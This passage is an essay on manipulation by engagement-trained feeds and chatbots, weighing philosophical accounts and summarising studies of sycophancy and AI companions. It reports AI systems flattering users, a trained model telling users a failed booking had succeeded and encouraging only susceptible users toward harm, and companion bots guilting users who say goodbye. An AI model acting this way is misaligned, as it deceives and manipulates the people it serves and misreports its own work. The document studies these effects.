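*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, which Gauthier and colleagues attribute partly to people continuing to follow accounts the algorithm had shown them. The algorithm's influence therefore passed partly through people's decisions to follow accounts, which are small but among the clearest ways to tell a platform what they want. The Twitter audit used those same decisions as its baseline, so its chronological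 tweets may already have reflected years of algorithmic suggestions.

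## Is an engagement-trained feed manipulating its users?

Someone who follows an account has chosen to follow it, even if an algorithm recommended it. Whether the algorithm manipulated them is harder to say. Manipulation usually means influence that is wrongful because of how it works on a person's decision-making. Philosophers disagree about what makes it wrongful, and they built most of their theories around cases where one person schemes against another.

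*The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) describes a hypothetical case with no obvious schemer. Alice means to spend her free evenings learning French. One evening she opens a social network called Sharely and sees photo after photo of her friends at parties and clubs. She has spent all her recent free evenings at home, and the photos make her increasingly dissatisfied with her life. Then an advertisement for a ticket seller appears. She clicks on it, finds a concert by a band she vaguely enjoys, invites her friend Brandon, and buys two tickets.

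Sharely trains a neural network to maximise the time people spend on the site and the number of advertisements they click. The network has learned that users like Alice tend to click on advertisements for nights out just after seeing friends enjoy one, especially in the evening. Nobody lied to Alice or took away any of her options. She made some decisions, such as picking the concert and inviting Brandon, but she never considered whether a night out mattered more to her than French.

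### Five accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting their weaknesses as a decision-maker. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Alice knows that she is looking at an advertisement, but not that it appeared at that moment because people in her state of mind click. Susser and colleagues give a similar example, which they would call manipulative, of a psychiatrist who advertises to people who seem depressed, at the times of day when they probably feel worst. Sharely's influence on Alice is hidden in the same way and exploits the same kind of weakness, so whether they would call it manipulation depends on whether anyone intended it.

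Familiarity makes such influence easier to miss. Susser and colleagues point out that once people are used to a device or an app, they stop noticing it and focus only on what it shows them.

Manipulation probably doesn't have to be secret, though. Nagging and guilt trips are hard to miss, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) observes, yet people commonly call them manipulative. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, adds the case of Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who sees more and more ads for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She knows exactly why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but begins to doubt whether she should stay childless. If manipulation had to be hidden, Alice could end it by reading an article about how feeds work, even if she then felt just as envious and bought the same tickets. Klenk also worries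 that requiring secrecy would make public education look like a complete remedy and put some of the blame on people who don't see through the trick.

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) argues that manipulation doesn't require secrecy. He defines a manipulator as someone who tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Iago manipulates Othello by making him jealous without cause, and a man manipulates his friend by sulking until the friend gives his choice of restaurant more weight than it deserves.

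Alice plausibly falls short in two ways. People photograph parties more often than evenings on the sofa, so the feed gives her a false idea of how her life compares with her friends'. Her envy also makes going out seem more important to her than it otherwise would. But Noggle judges an influence by the influencer's intention, measured against the influencer's own idea of what is best for the other person. An advertiser who sincerely believes that people like Alice should get out more is not manipulating her, just as someone who sincerely says the earth is flat isn't lying. On this account, Sharely has manipulated Alice only if somebody there thought her envy was misplaced and set out to cause it.

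Another approach is to judge the manipulator's character. Baron's 2003 address *Manipulativeness* treats being manipulative as a vice on Aristotle's model, where a virtue lies between two extremes. Manipulative people steer others too much, in the wrong way or towards the wrong ends. People at the other extreme influence others too little, like a friend who watches someone make a terrible mistake and says nothing. A neural network has no character to judge, but the people who run Sharely do. A product manager who adopts whatever raises clicks, and never wonders why it works, seems to have something like Baron's vice. That is a criticism of the manager, though, and it would hold even if Alice had ignored the advertisement.

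Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. Someone acts manipulatively if they aim to get another person to do, think or feel something, and disregard whether their method reveals any reasons that person has for doing so. For an app's notifications, the test is whether the designers would still have sent them if they gave users no insight into why responding was worthwhile. Sharely aims to get Alice to click, and it would show her the photos and the advertisement in that order whether or not they helped her see a good reason to go to a concert. Klenk would therefore say that Sharely acts manipulatively. The drawback is that a great deal of ordinary selling is then manipulative too, as is much of what parents do with small children. Klenk accepts this and separates whether an influence is manipulative from whether it is wrong, which means that calling a feed manipulative is no longer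 much of a complaint.

The last account leaves out the influencer's state of mind. Pepp, Sterken and colleagues, in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), propose that an influence is manipulation only if it occurs partly because it tends to have the effect it has. They need this condition to exclude accidents. In their example, Jane, who is superstitious about stepping on cracks, mistakes a streak of mud for one. The mud gives her a false belief and a pointless fear, but it isn't on the pavement because it frightens people like her. Sharely's sequence of photos and advertisement, by contrast, ended up in Alice's feed because it gets clicks from people like her. The Cardiff University blog post *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* also recommends concentrating on influence that isn't accidental.

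Graff thinks Pepp and colleagues are on the right track but objects that nobody can usually explain why a neural network produced a particular output. This objection is only partly right. Sharely chose to train the network on clicks, so we know that the sequence appears because it produces clicks. We don't know whether it does so by making people insecure. The photos may instead remind users that they like going out, in which case the feed is closer to a friend's suggestion than to a trick. Sharely could investigate this, for example by checking whether the sequence gets more clicks from people who feel worse after seeing the photos.

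Graff also gives a variation on the story that any account of manipulation should handle. Instead of seeing the advertisement, Alice happens to get a message from Brandon asking if she wants to come to the concert. She is just as insecure and says yes for the same bad reasons, but Brandon doesn't know what she has been looking at and clearly hasn't manipulated her. The table compares this case with the original and with a version in which Alice knows how the feed works.

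| Account of manipulation | Sharely's advertisement | The same, if Alice knows how the feed works | Brandon's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes, if somebody intended it | No | No |
| Leading someone away from ideals | Only if somebody meant to mislead her | Only if somebody meant to mislead her | No |
| A vice of character | Depends on the people at Sharely | Depends on the people at Sharely | No |
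| Careless influence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Influence that occurs because it works | Yes, if it works through her insecurity | Yes, if it works through her insecurity | No |

Brandon's case isn't manipulation under any of the five accounts, so it can't help us choose between them. The middle column is more useful. The hidden-influence account implies that Alice's knowledge alone turns manipulation into something else, which seems wrong and is a reason to reject that account. The other disagreements are mostly about how much an influencer has to intend.

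### Who intended it?

Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, distinguish the general requirement that a manipulator be capable of intentions from the specific requirement that the manipulator have a particular intention. Noggle's account includes the specific requirement, since the manipulator must be trying to lead someone astray. Graff considers whether the company Sharely, its staff or its algorithm might have such an intention.

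The company is the natural candidate for having a manipulative intention, since people often speak of what a company wants. But most philosophers who write about group intentions reduce them to the intentions of individuals. Another view is that a company intends something if that intention best explains its behaviour. Graff replies that companies control their statements too carefully for outsiders to infer much from them, and that what they do reveal is too general. For example, Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen cite Google's advice to app developers to "consider multiple monetization models" as evidence of a manipulative intention, but wanting to make money doesn't show how a company intends to make it.

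Graff gives up too quickly on finding the intention in the company. A company's training targets are better evidence of its intentions than its public statements, and they can be quite specific. X's published code lists fifteen actions that its feed predicts, and someone at X chose the weight of each one. If Sharely rewards its network for clicks on advertisements, Sharely intends people to click on them. That intention is enough for Klenk's account but not for Noggle's, because Sharely can want Alice to click without wanting her to click for a bad reason.

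That gap could narrow if a company knew how its system affected users. In 2017 *The Australian* reported on an internal Facebook document that described detecting when teenagers felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". Facebook denied using this information to target advertisements. Suppose Sharely had similar research showing that the sequence works by making people insecure, and kept using it. It would then know about Alice's lapse in advance and profit from it. Sharely might still say that it would be just as pleased if she clicked for a good reason. Strictly speaking, that would be a defence against Noggle's charge, but not many people would find it reassuring.

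The staff are harder to accuse than the company. One team might train the model that orders posts, another the model that chooses advertisements, while a third sells the advertising space. None of them planned Alice's evening. Graff cites work on collective responsibility by Ibo van de Poel and Lambèr Royakkers, who argue that a harm may be foreseeable to a group even when no individual in it could reasonably have foreseen it. In another chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's edited book, Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt similarly describe manipulation by engagement-maximising systems as a collective phenomenon that we can't trace to any individual's intentions.

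This defence is stronger for what a feed learns than for how a company designs the app around it. Graff notes that real platforms tend to use separate algorithms for posts and advertisements, so it may be that no person or single program put together the sequence Alice saw. But a designer has to propose features like autoplay and infinite scroll, and a manager has to approve them. If they were approved because people find it hard to stop watching, that is the kind of intention Noggle was looking for.

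That leaves the algorithm. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether machines can have intentions, and Graff sensibly doesn't want a case against social media to depend on the outcome. Klenk doubted in 2021 that most artificial intelligence could aim to reveal reasons, since it couldn't grasp cause and effect. That may no longer be true of the best language models, but a network that only forecasts clicks is much simpler. We can explain everything Sharely's network does by its training and data, without supposing that it wants Alice to feel insecure.

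Another response is that someone can be manipulated without a manipulator. In a later paper, *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) separates acting manipulatively from being manipulated. On this view, a person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, whether or not anyone intended the injustice. This would let us say that Sharely's feed manipulated Alice even if nobody at the company did. But we would first have to show that the feed treated her unjustly, and we asked about manipulation in order to find that out.

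### Wrong because it is negligent

Graff argues that a feed can wrong its users even if nobody intends it to. Online influence is wrong, on this view, if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and whoever exerts it could refrain, unless something outweighs the wrong. Similarly, a housing company that neglects a building wrongs its tenants if the building collapses on them, whether or not it meant to. Graff stays neutral on whether to call such influence manipulation.

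Autonomy here means a person's capacity to act for reasons of their own and in line with their commitments, so Graff's view has two conditions. The first is that people must be able to act for good reasons. Someone who sees a dentist about a toothache acts for a reason, but it isn't a good one if the dentist bribed her way through dental school. A feed can interfere by presenting false news as fact or playing on an irrational fear. It might also weaken skills people need to recognise good reasons, such as concentration and memory.

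The second condition is that a person's decisions fit reasonably well with their wider commitments. Alice could spend an evening well in several ways, and reasons alone may not settle which to choose. Her decision to learn French gives her a reason to study that other people don't have. Going to one concert instead makes little difference to that plan, but if the feed exploits her insecurity every evening, her French may lapse without her ever deciding to give it up. Graff allows her to drop the plan, as long as she does so knowingly. The condition is therefore well suited to assessing low-deliberation behaviour, because people can abandon plans gradually in this way.

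An influence can satisfy the first condition and fail the second. Suppose Sharely added a note to the advertisement telling Alice that her activity suggested an interest in more active evenings, and she agreed on reflection. She would then be acting for a reason she recognises. But her passing mood may still have made that reason seem stronger than it was, and once the mood fades she may feel that the decision wasn't really hers. Graff counts both creating such a mood and taking advantage of an existing one as risks to autonomy, so the risk is present whether the photos made Alice insecure or the software only detected that she was.

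Friends influence our moods too, but Graff argues that feeds are riskier for two reasons. Feeds can use signals that a friend would miss, such as scrolling speed and cursor movements. They are also unselective, because a reward based on clicks gives the network no reason to hold back when its influence would work against a person's considered decision. A considerate friend might describe a famine vividly to make someone donate, but would hesitate if they knew the person had decided, after long thought, to give to wildlife conservation instead.

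Nys and Engelen object that this kind of criticism assumes people would act autonomously without the feed, when moods and chance events often lead them astray anyway. Graff replies that autonomy comes in degrees, so a feed can make people less autonomous even if they were never fully autonomous. Graff also argues that we don't have to prove harm in a particular case, just as exposing someone to asbestos is wrong whether or not they develop cancer.

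The asbestos comparison works only if people are generally more autonomous away from a feed than on one, as Graff acknowledges. We know asbestos is dangerous because researchers compared people who were exposed to it with people who weren't. Graff leaves the corresponding evidence on feeds to later work, and some of the existing evidence doesn't help the argument. Findings on social media and self-esteem, for instance, are inconclusive and differ a lot between individuals. People who left Instagram in the 2020 deactivation experiment spent all the time they saved on other apps, so Alice's realistic alternative to an evening on Sharely may be an evening on something very similar.

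The best evidence for Graff's claim probably comes from experiments on self-control. When participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment set limits on their own use, this showed that their behaviour didn't match their plans, which is close to what Graff means by a loss of coherence. But if Alice had never thought about how to spend her evenings, such limits wouldn't show that Sharely was determining how she spent them.

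Graff's other requirement, that the influencer could refrain, also needs to be stricter, because almost any company could meet it by shutting down. A more useful test is whether the company could avoid the risk without unreasonable loss to its users or itself. Sharely could, for instance, stop using signs of a user's mood to time advertisements. With this stricter requirement, Graff's view seems the most promising of those considered here, because the main dispute is then about evidence that a company or regulator can collect, rather than about the company's intentions.

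### Is it a failure of autonomy to act from habit?

Alice put some thought into buying her tickets, but much of what people do on a feed involves less thought, such as opening the app when a notification arrives or letting the next video play. We might conclude that influencing people through habit always undermines their autonomy, because it doesn't engage their judgement.

Acting without deliberation is not in itself a failure of autonomy. Drivers who brake for cyclists without thinking, and people who phone their mother every Sunday, have habits that express what they care about. Alice will probably learn French only if studying becomes a habit too. Nobody could get through a morning if they had to weigh the reasons for every act. In the diaries that Rebar and colleagues collected, people also intended most of the actions that habit started.

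The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related problem with defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. If "bypassing" means cutting out deliberation completely, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, hardly any real manipulation qualifies. If it means any non-rational influence, dressing up for a date counts as manipulation.

Susser and colleagues allow for the fact that people often act out of habit. They require only that people be able in principle to reflect on their motives and endorse them, not that they do so each time they act. Graff similarly requires only that a person could find a line of reasoning behind the act if they thought about it. On this view, a habit is a person's own if they would endorse it on reflection and could change it if they didn't.

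Noggle makes a related point about conditioning with a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly got him to lecture from the hallway by paying attention only when he stepped towards the door. Such conditioning can give someone a desire without changing their beliefs about what they have reason to do. But if a psychologist uses the same technique to help a patient want what the patient already thinks worth wanting, Noggle calls it therapy. So training someone to open a feed sixty times a day isn't objectionable in itself, but it becomes so if that person can see no good reason to open it that often.

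Evidence that someone endorses a habit isn't evidence that they could change it, or vice versa. The Netflix viewers who planned to turn autoplay back on after the experiment had tried both settings, so they seem both to endorse their habit of letting episodes run and to be able to change it. The participants in *Digital Addiction* who set time limits and then kept asking for extra minutes did not endorse all of their use and had trouble changing it. Someone who has scrolled contentedly every night for years and never tried to stop may endorse the habit, but nobody, including them, knows how easily they could give it up.

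Companies have a good deal of control over how easily people can change their habits. They decide whether a setting exists, how many screens it takes to reach it, and whether an update resets it. They have less control over whether people endorse those habits, though still some.

### When the feed shapes what people endorse

Suppose Alice stays on Sharely for three years. She goes to many concerts, forgets about French and comes to think of herself as someone who likes to be out. She now sincerely endorses the way she spends her evenings. This could happen because, as Graff describes, a person who fails often enough to follow a commitment may start to question the commitment itself. Something similar may have happened on X, where people who returned to a chronological feed kept following accounts the algorithm had shown them.

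Philosophers faced this difficulty long before social media. Harry Frankfurt influentially held that people act freely when their desires fit their desires about what to desire. Critics replied that oppression can shape both kinds of desire. In an example from Thomas Hill, a wife willingly puts her husband's wishes before her own because she grew up learning to do so. Her desires fit together perfectly, but it would be odd to treat that as proof of her autonomy.

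Graff describes two ways to strengthen the requirement. On a procedural view, a preference is autonomous only if the person acquired it in an acceptable way. On a substantive view, some preferences, such as a wish to sell oneself into slavery, can't be autonomous however the person acquired them. The substantive view doesn't help much with Alice. There is nothing wrong with liking concerts, so any complaint she has must be about how she came to like them.

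But other people shape everyone's preferences. Brandon might have turned Alice into a regular concertgoer just as effectively, and her wish to learn French may have come from a teacher she admired. If outside influence disqualified a preference, she would have none left. A procedural test therefore has to identify what was wrong with this particular influence. We could tell Alice how Sharely's network selected what she saw and ask whether she still stands by the result. She might say she is glad it got her out of the house. Her answer would carry some weight, although three years of using Sharely will also have shaped it.

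Asking people after some time away doesn't fully solve the problem. *Digital Addiction* used payments to show that how much people want to use an app depends partly on how much they have used it lately. After a month without Sharely, Alice might want something different from what she wants today, and it isn't obvious that either preference should count for more.

For this reason, whether people can revise a habit is a better guide than whether they endorse it. We can ask whether Alice gets occasions to reconsider, can see alternatives, and can change course easily, without having to find out what she would have wanted if Sharely had never existed. An experimenter can vary all three conditions. They don't guarantee that she will choose well, and if she never wants to reconsider, she may be no better off for being able to. But a company that makes it hard to leave or change settings can't cite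 its users' satisfaction as proof that they are free.

### Nudges that use the same inattention

Governments and employers also take advantage of people's inattention, often to help them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call this a nudge when it deliberately changes how a choice is presented, with the aim of improving what people choose without removing any options. An employer might enrol staff in a pension unless they opt out, or a cafeteria might put fruit at eye level. A cafeteria that sells more fruit this way relies on customers not thinking very hard, much as a feed does.

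Accounts of manipulation differ on whether the cafeteria is manipulative. Susser and colleagues think it plausibly is, because it works outside people's awareness and exploits a bias, but they don't think this of a nutrition label. On Noggle's account, a manager who sincerely believes that customers have most reason to eat fruit isn't manipulating them. On Klenk's account the manager is, having chosen the arrangement because it works and not because it shows customers why fruit is worth eating. Graff could accept the arrangement as non-manipulative if most customers already want to eat healthily. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, revised in March 2026, philosophers have reached no consensus on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative.

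Some influence on users is unavoidable, but that doesn't excuse choosing a harmful one. Defenders of nudging often appeal to this inevitability, arguing that some food has to go at eye level, so it may as well be fruit. Sharely could argue the same way, because every feed has to show its posts in some order. The Stanford Encyclopedia has a good reply, which is that passengers on a crowded train are bound to bump into one another, but this doesn't entitle a man to bump a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview.

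If exploiting inattention were always wrong, the pension scheme would be wrong as well as the feed. Susser and colleagues come close to accepting this. They hold that even well-meant manipulation does some harm because it leaves people unable to understand their own behaviour, although a large enough benefit can justify it. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture even though a decorator might do it better. This seems right about furniture and careers, but it is less convincing about pension paperwork, which many people would gladly let someone else handle.

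Suppose, in a variation on Alice's case, that Sharely has data showing that she plans to learn French. When it detects that she is feeling insecure, it shows her an advertisement for an evening class instead of one for a concert, because she is most likely to sign up in that mood. The result fits her commitments, so there is little to object to under Graff's second condition. Yet Sharely is using her insecurity to steer her, and she might well be annoyed to find out. If she had asked Sharely to push her towards French whenever she was wavering, most of the objection would disappear.

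It therefore matters whether people agreed to an intervention, as well as whether it benefits them. People who install one sec have asked for an interruption, and they can delete the app. Its pause also gives them a moment to think, whereas the cafeteria relies on people not thinking. Turning autoplay off by default is a mixed case. Like turning it on by default, it relies on viewers leaving the setting alone, but they then have to start each episode themselves. Those who never asked for the change can reasonably expect to reverse it as easily as they could have turned autoplay off before.

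## Chatbots that learn from approval and companions that resist goodbyes

Approval is a more deliberate signal than watch time, because pressing the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's reply takes a small decision and lingering on a video may not. Training a chatbot on approval can still reward flattery, since people usually rate a reply before they have acted on its advice, and most of us like to hear that we are right. Researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

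### How approval enters training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company turns a general language model into ChatGPT. The model first learns to imitate good responses written by people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them using a set of reward signals, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it, and OpenAI chooses how much each one counts.

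Suppose someone who has just argued with their boss asks a chatbot whether to resign tonight. In this invented example, a candid reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for the user's likely approval, and a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and quality has weight 1 − w, the candid reply scores 0.8 − 0.3w overall and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3w, so they tie when w is one third. At w = 0.25, training favours the candid reply, and it still does after a change that adds 0.05 to w. A second such change brings w to 0.35, and training then favours the flattering reply.

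On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The update was meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, and it added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

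OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions. It had measured those reactions partly by thumbs-up ratings, so it judged the training partly by the same kind of approval it had used in the training.

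By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let testers' misgivings block a release even when the metrics look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Neither statement separates the effects of the individual changes, so the thumbs-up signal probably contributed to the problem, but this has not been proven.

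### A model that flatters only the susceptible

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when training rewards only approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play its users. In each round, the simulated users rated their conversations, and the researchers retrained the model towards highly rated responses and away from low-rated ones.

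Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In conversations resembling therapy, the model encouraged people who wanted to use drugs or commit violence. In another setting, its ticket-booking tool failed, and it learned to tell users that the booking had gone through.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, meaning they would approve of harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Training produces this behaviour because it gets the most approval. If 20 of 1,000 users approve only of encouragement and the other 980 only of sound advice, then sound advice for everyone gets 980 approvals, encouragement for everyone gets 20, and a model that can tell the two groups apart gets all 1,000. The company would see approval rise by two percentage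 points, and most users would notice nothing. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the change in the experiment.

Two remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety examples, even as three-quarters of the training data, barely reduced the harm in the therapy conversations but improved the model's test scores. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. With the booking tool, though, this filtering led the model to talk people out of their trips instead of lying about bookings, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

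It is hard to say how often this would happen with real users. The simulated users' descriptions contained clear hints, for example that someone was gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, although targeting also occurred when the model wasn't told that these users were gullible. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and the researchers call one setting's setup unrealistic. A company would normally combine approval with other signals, as OpenAI does. The experiment does show that an ordinary training goal can lead to targeted harm without anyone intending it, which is hard to reconcile with accounts of manipulation that require intent.

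### How much current models flatter

The withdrawn version of GPT-4o was an extreme case, but milder flattery is common. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or breaking the law. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. According to the study's 2025 preprint, people still trusted the sycophantic model more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

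Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, point out that this experiment compared a flattering AI with an unflattering one, so it can't show whether people would have done better without AI. They gave 1,500 participants decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people with opposite leanings who used the chatbot made choices that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those of people who hadn't used it. Of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed, 82% expected the chatbot to drive people with opposite leanings further apart.

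Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people are used to flattery from chatbots and discount it, but still learn from the facts and counterarguments chatbots give. They also sent their experiment's opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these were about as sycophantic as the model in the experiment, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. The trend is reassuring, but the typical model still leans towards what the user already thinks.

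The two studies found different results on whether people want flattery. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to flatter more, participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. But in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people discussed a personal matter with three unlabelled chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one over a neutral one and a challenging one. They said it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. These results are compatible if people like some flattery, dislike a great deal of it, and want more of it when discussing a personal matter than when choosing an investment.

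### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer conversation with an artificial friend, partner or fictional character. Users often say goodbye before leaving, as they would to a person, which lets the app detect exactly when they are about to go. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found a goodbye in 23% of conversations with an older chatbot called Cleverbot and in about 12% in two other datasets. In the longest conversations, the share could exceed half.

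The researchers tested how six apps respond to a goodbye, running 200 tests on each. In each test, a language model wrote four friendly messages, the researchers sent a standard goodbye, and two researchers classified the reply. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies contained what they call emotional manipulation, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some replies made the user feel guilty, some hinted at something the user would miss, and some described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support wellbeing, produced none.

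The 37.4% includes some mild remarks, and the most common type, about a third of the total, suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which a friend might also say. On three of the apps the researchers talked to popular characters, some of which may be clingy because their creators wrote them that way. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies came from training, from the companies' instructions or from neither, so the audit doesn't show that anyone optimised the replies for engagement.

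The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. They asked 1,161 American adults to talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, and participants could leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies, though the neutral one was blander, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

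| Reply to the goodbye | Average stay afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

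In a follow-up with 1,160 people, those who got the "one more thing" reply were much more curious than those who got a neutral one, but expected no more enjoyment from continuing, so expected enjoyment doesn't explain why people stayed. Participants who had talked for only five minutes beforehand were as easy to keep in the conversation as those who had talked for 15, so the tactic doesn't need an established relationship.

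De Freitas and colleagues report that manipulative replies raised engagement by up to 14 times, but the extra time was only 82 seconds. Users also have to send at least one more message to find out what the "one more thing" is. More importantly, participants said goodbye because the experimenters told them to. Some may have been happy to go on talking, so the experiment can't show how long such a reply would keep someone who needed to sleep. It does show that people respond to these replies in ways that a company could use.

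The last column of the table suggests that a company that tested replies by session length and cancellations would probably end up with the curiosity hook, even if nobody there had set out to manipulate users. The curiosity hook kept people chatting longest without making them want to quit the app, although they still rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply. Needy and forceful replies also kept people chatting for a while, but made them want to quit.

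Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied longer relationships in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. They interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chat histories. One woman's companion asked her every morning whether she really loved him, and kept asking however often she said yes. Another participant had decided to delete the app after an exam, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. When a third tried to end a relationship with a possessive character, the character threatened to kill himself, which frightened her even though she knew he wasn't real.

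Chen and Hiniker call these "Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns", meaning designs that exploit people's impulse to care for a relationship in order to benefit the company. The name implies a motive that interviews with users can't establish. Another user had created the character who threatened suicide, basing him on a mentally ill character from a book. The researchers also recruited through online communities and approached people who had posted about their companions, so we can't infer from the study how common such experiences are. The study is valuable for its detail about what users were doing, which was reassuring someone, apologising, or hiding a real boyfriend by calling him a "boy best friend", rather than scrolling absently.

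### Wanting a companion more and liking it less

Psychologists distinguish liking something, the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, the motivation to seek it out. The two usually go together, but in addiction people may want something more while enjoying it less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether this can happen with chatbots.

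The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of five versions of a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The versions differed in how much they acted as if they wanted a relationship with the user, for instance by joking, claiming feelings or showing personal interest. The researchers controlled the degree of this behaviour by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity or subtracting it.

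In the first conversation, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points higher than the colder ones for engagement on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. Companies usually train models on people's reactions to single conversations, when warmth has its greatest advantage, so those reactions will overstate how much users will like a warm model after a month.

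Wanting, however, increased. Participants became sadder each week about their conversations ending, especially with warmer versions. People who had talked to warm versions were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. But they felt less and less understood, which counts against the kinder explanation that they were settling into a comfortable friendship. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose their daily conversations, so it may partly be a reaction to the end of the study.

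The researchers classify 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. Even if the two changes were unrelated, about 28% would show both by chance, because wanting rose for about 68% of participants and liking fell for about 41%. Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives better evidence. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 assigned to a warm version instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 when they also discussed personal and emotional topics instead of politics.

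Warmth neither improved nor harmed people's emotional or social health over the month. People became most attached to moderately warm versions, while the warmest put them off. Kirk and colleagues also measured 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that warmth rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was already close to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment.

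Flattery from a chatbot can also make people slightly less satisfied with their real social lives. In a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues with 1,364 Americans, those who discussed personal matters with a sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for those who used a neutral one. They spent just as much time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the drop to comparison, since participants felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people they knew.

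Chatbots may affect people's social lives even when people don't use them for company. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Most used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely (by 0.10 standard deviations) and saw more people in person, and some said they had asked family or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. Their mood and general wellbeing didn't change. More of the one-day group dropped out (26% against 14%), which makes the loneliness result less certain.

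### Is it habit?

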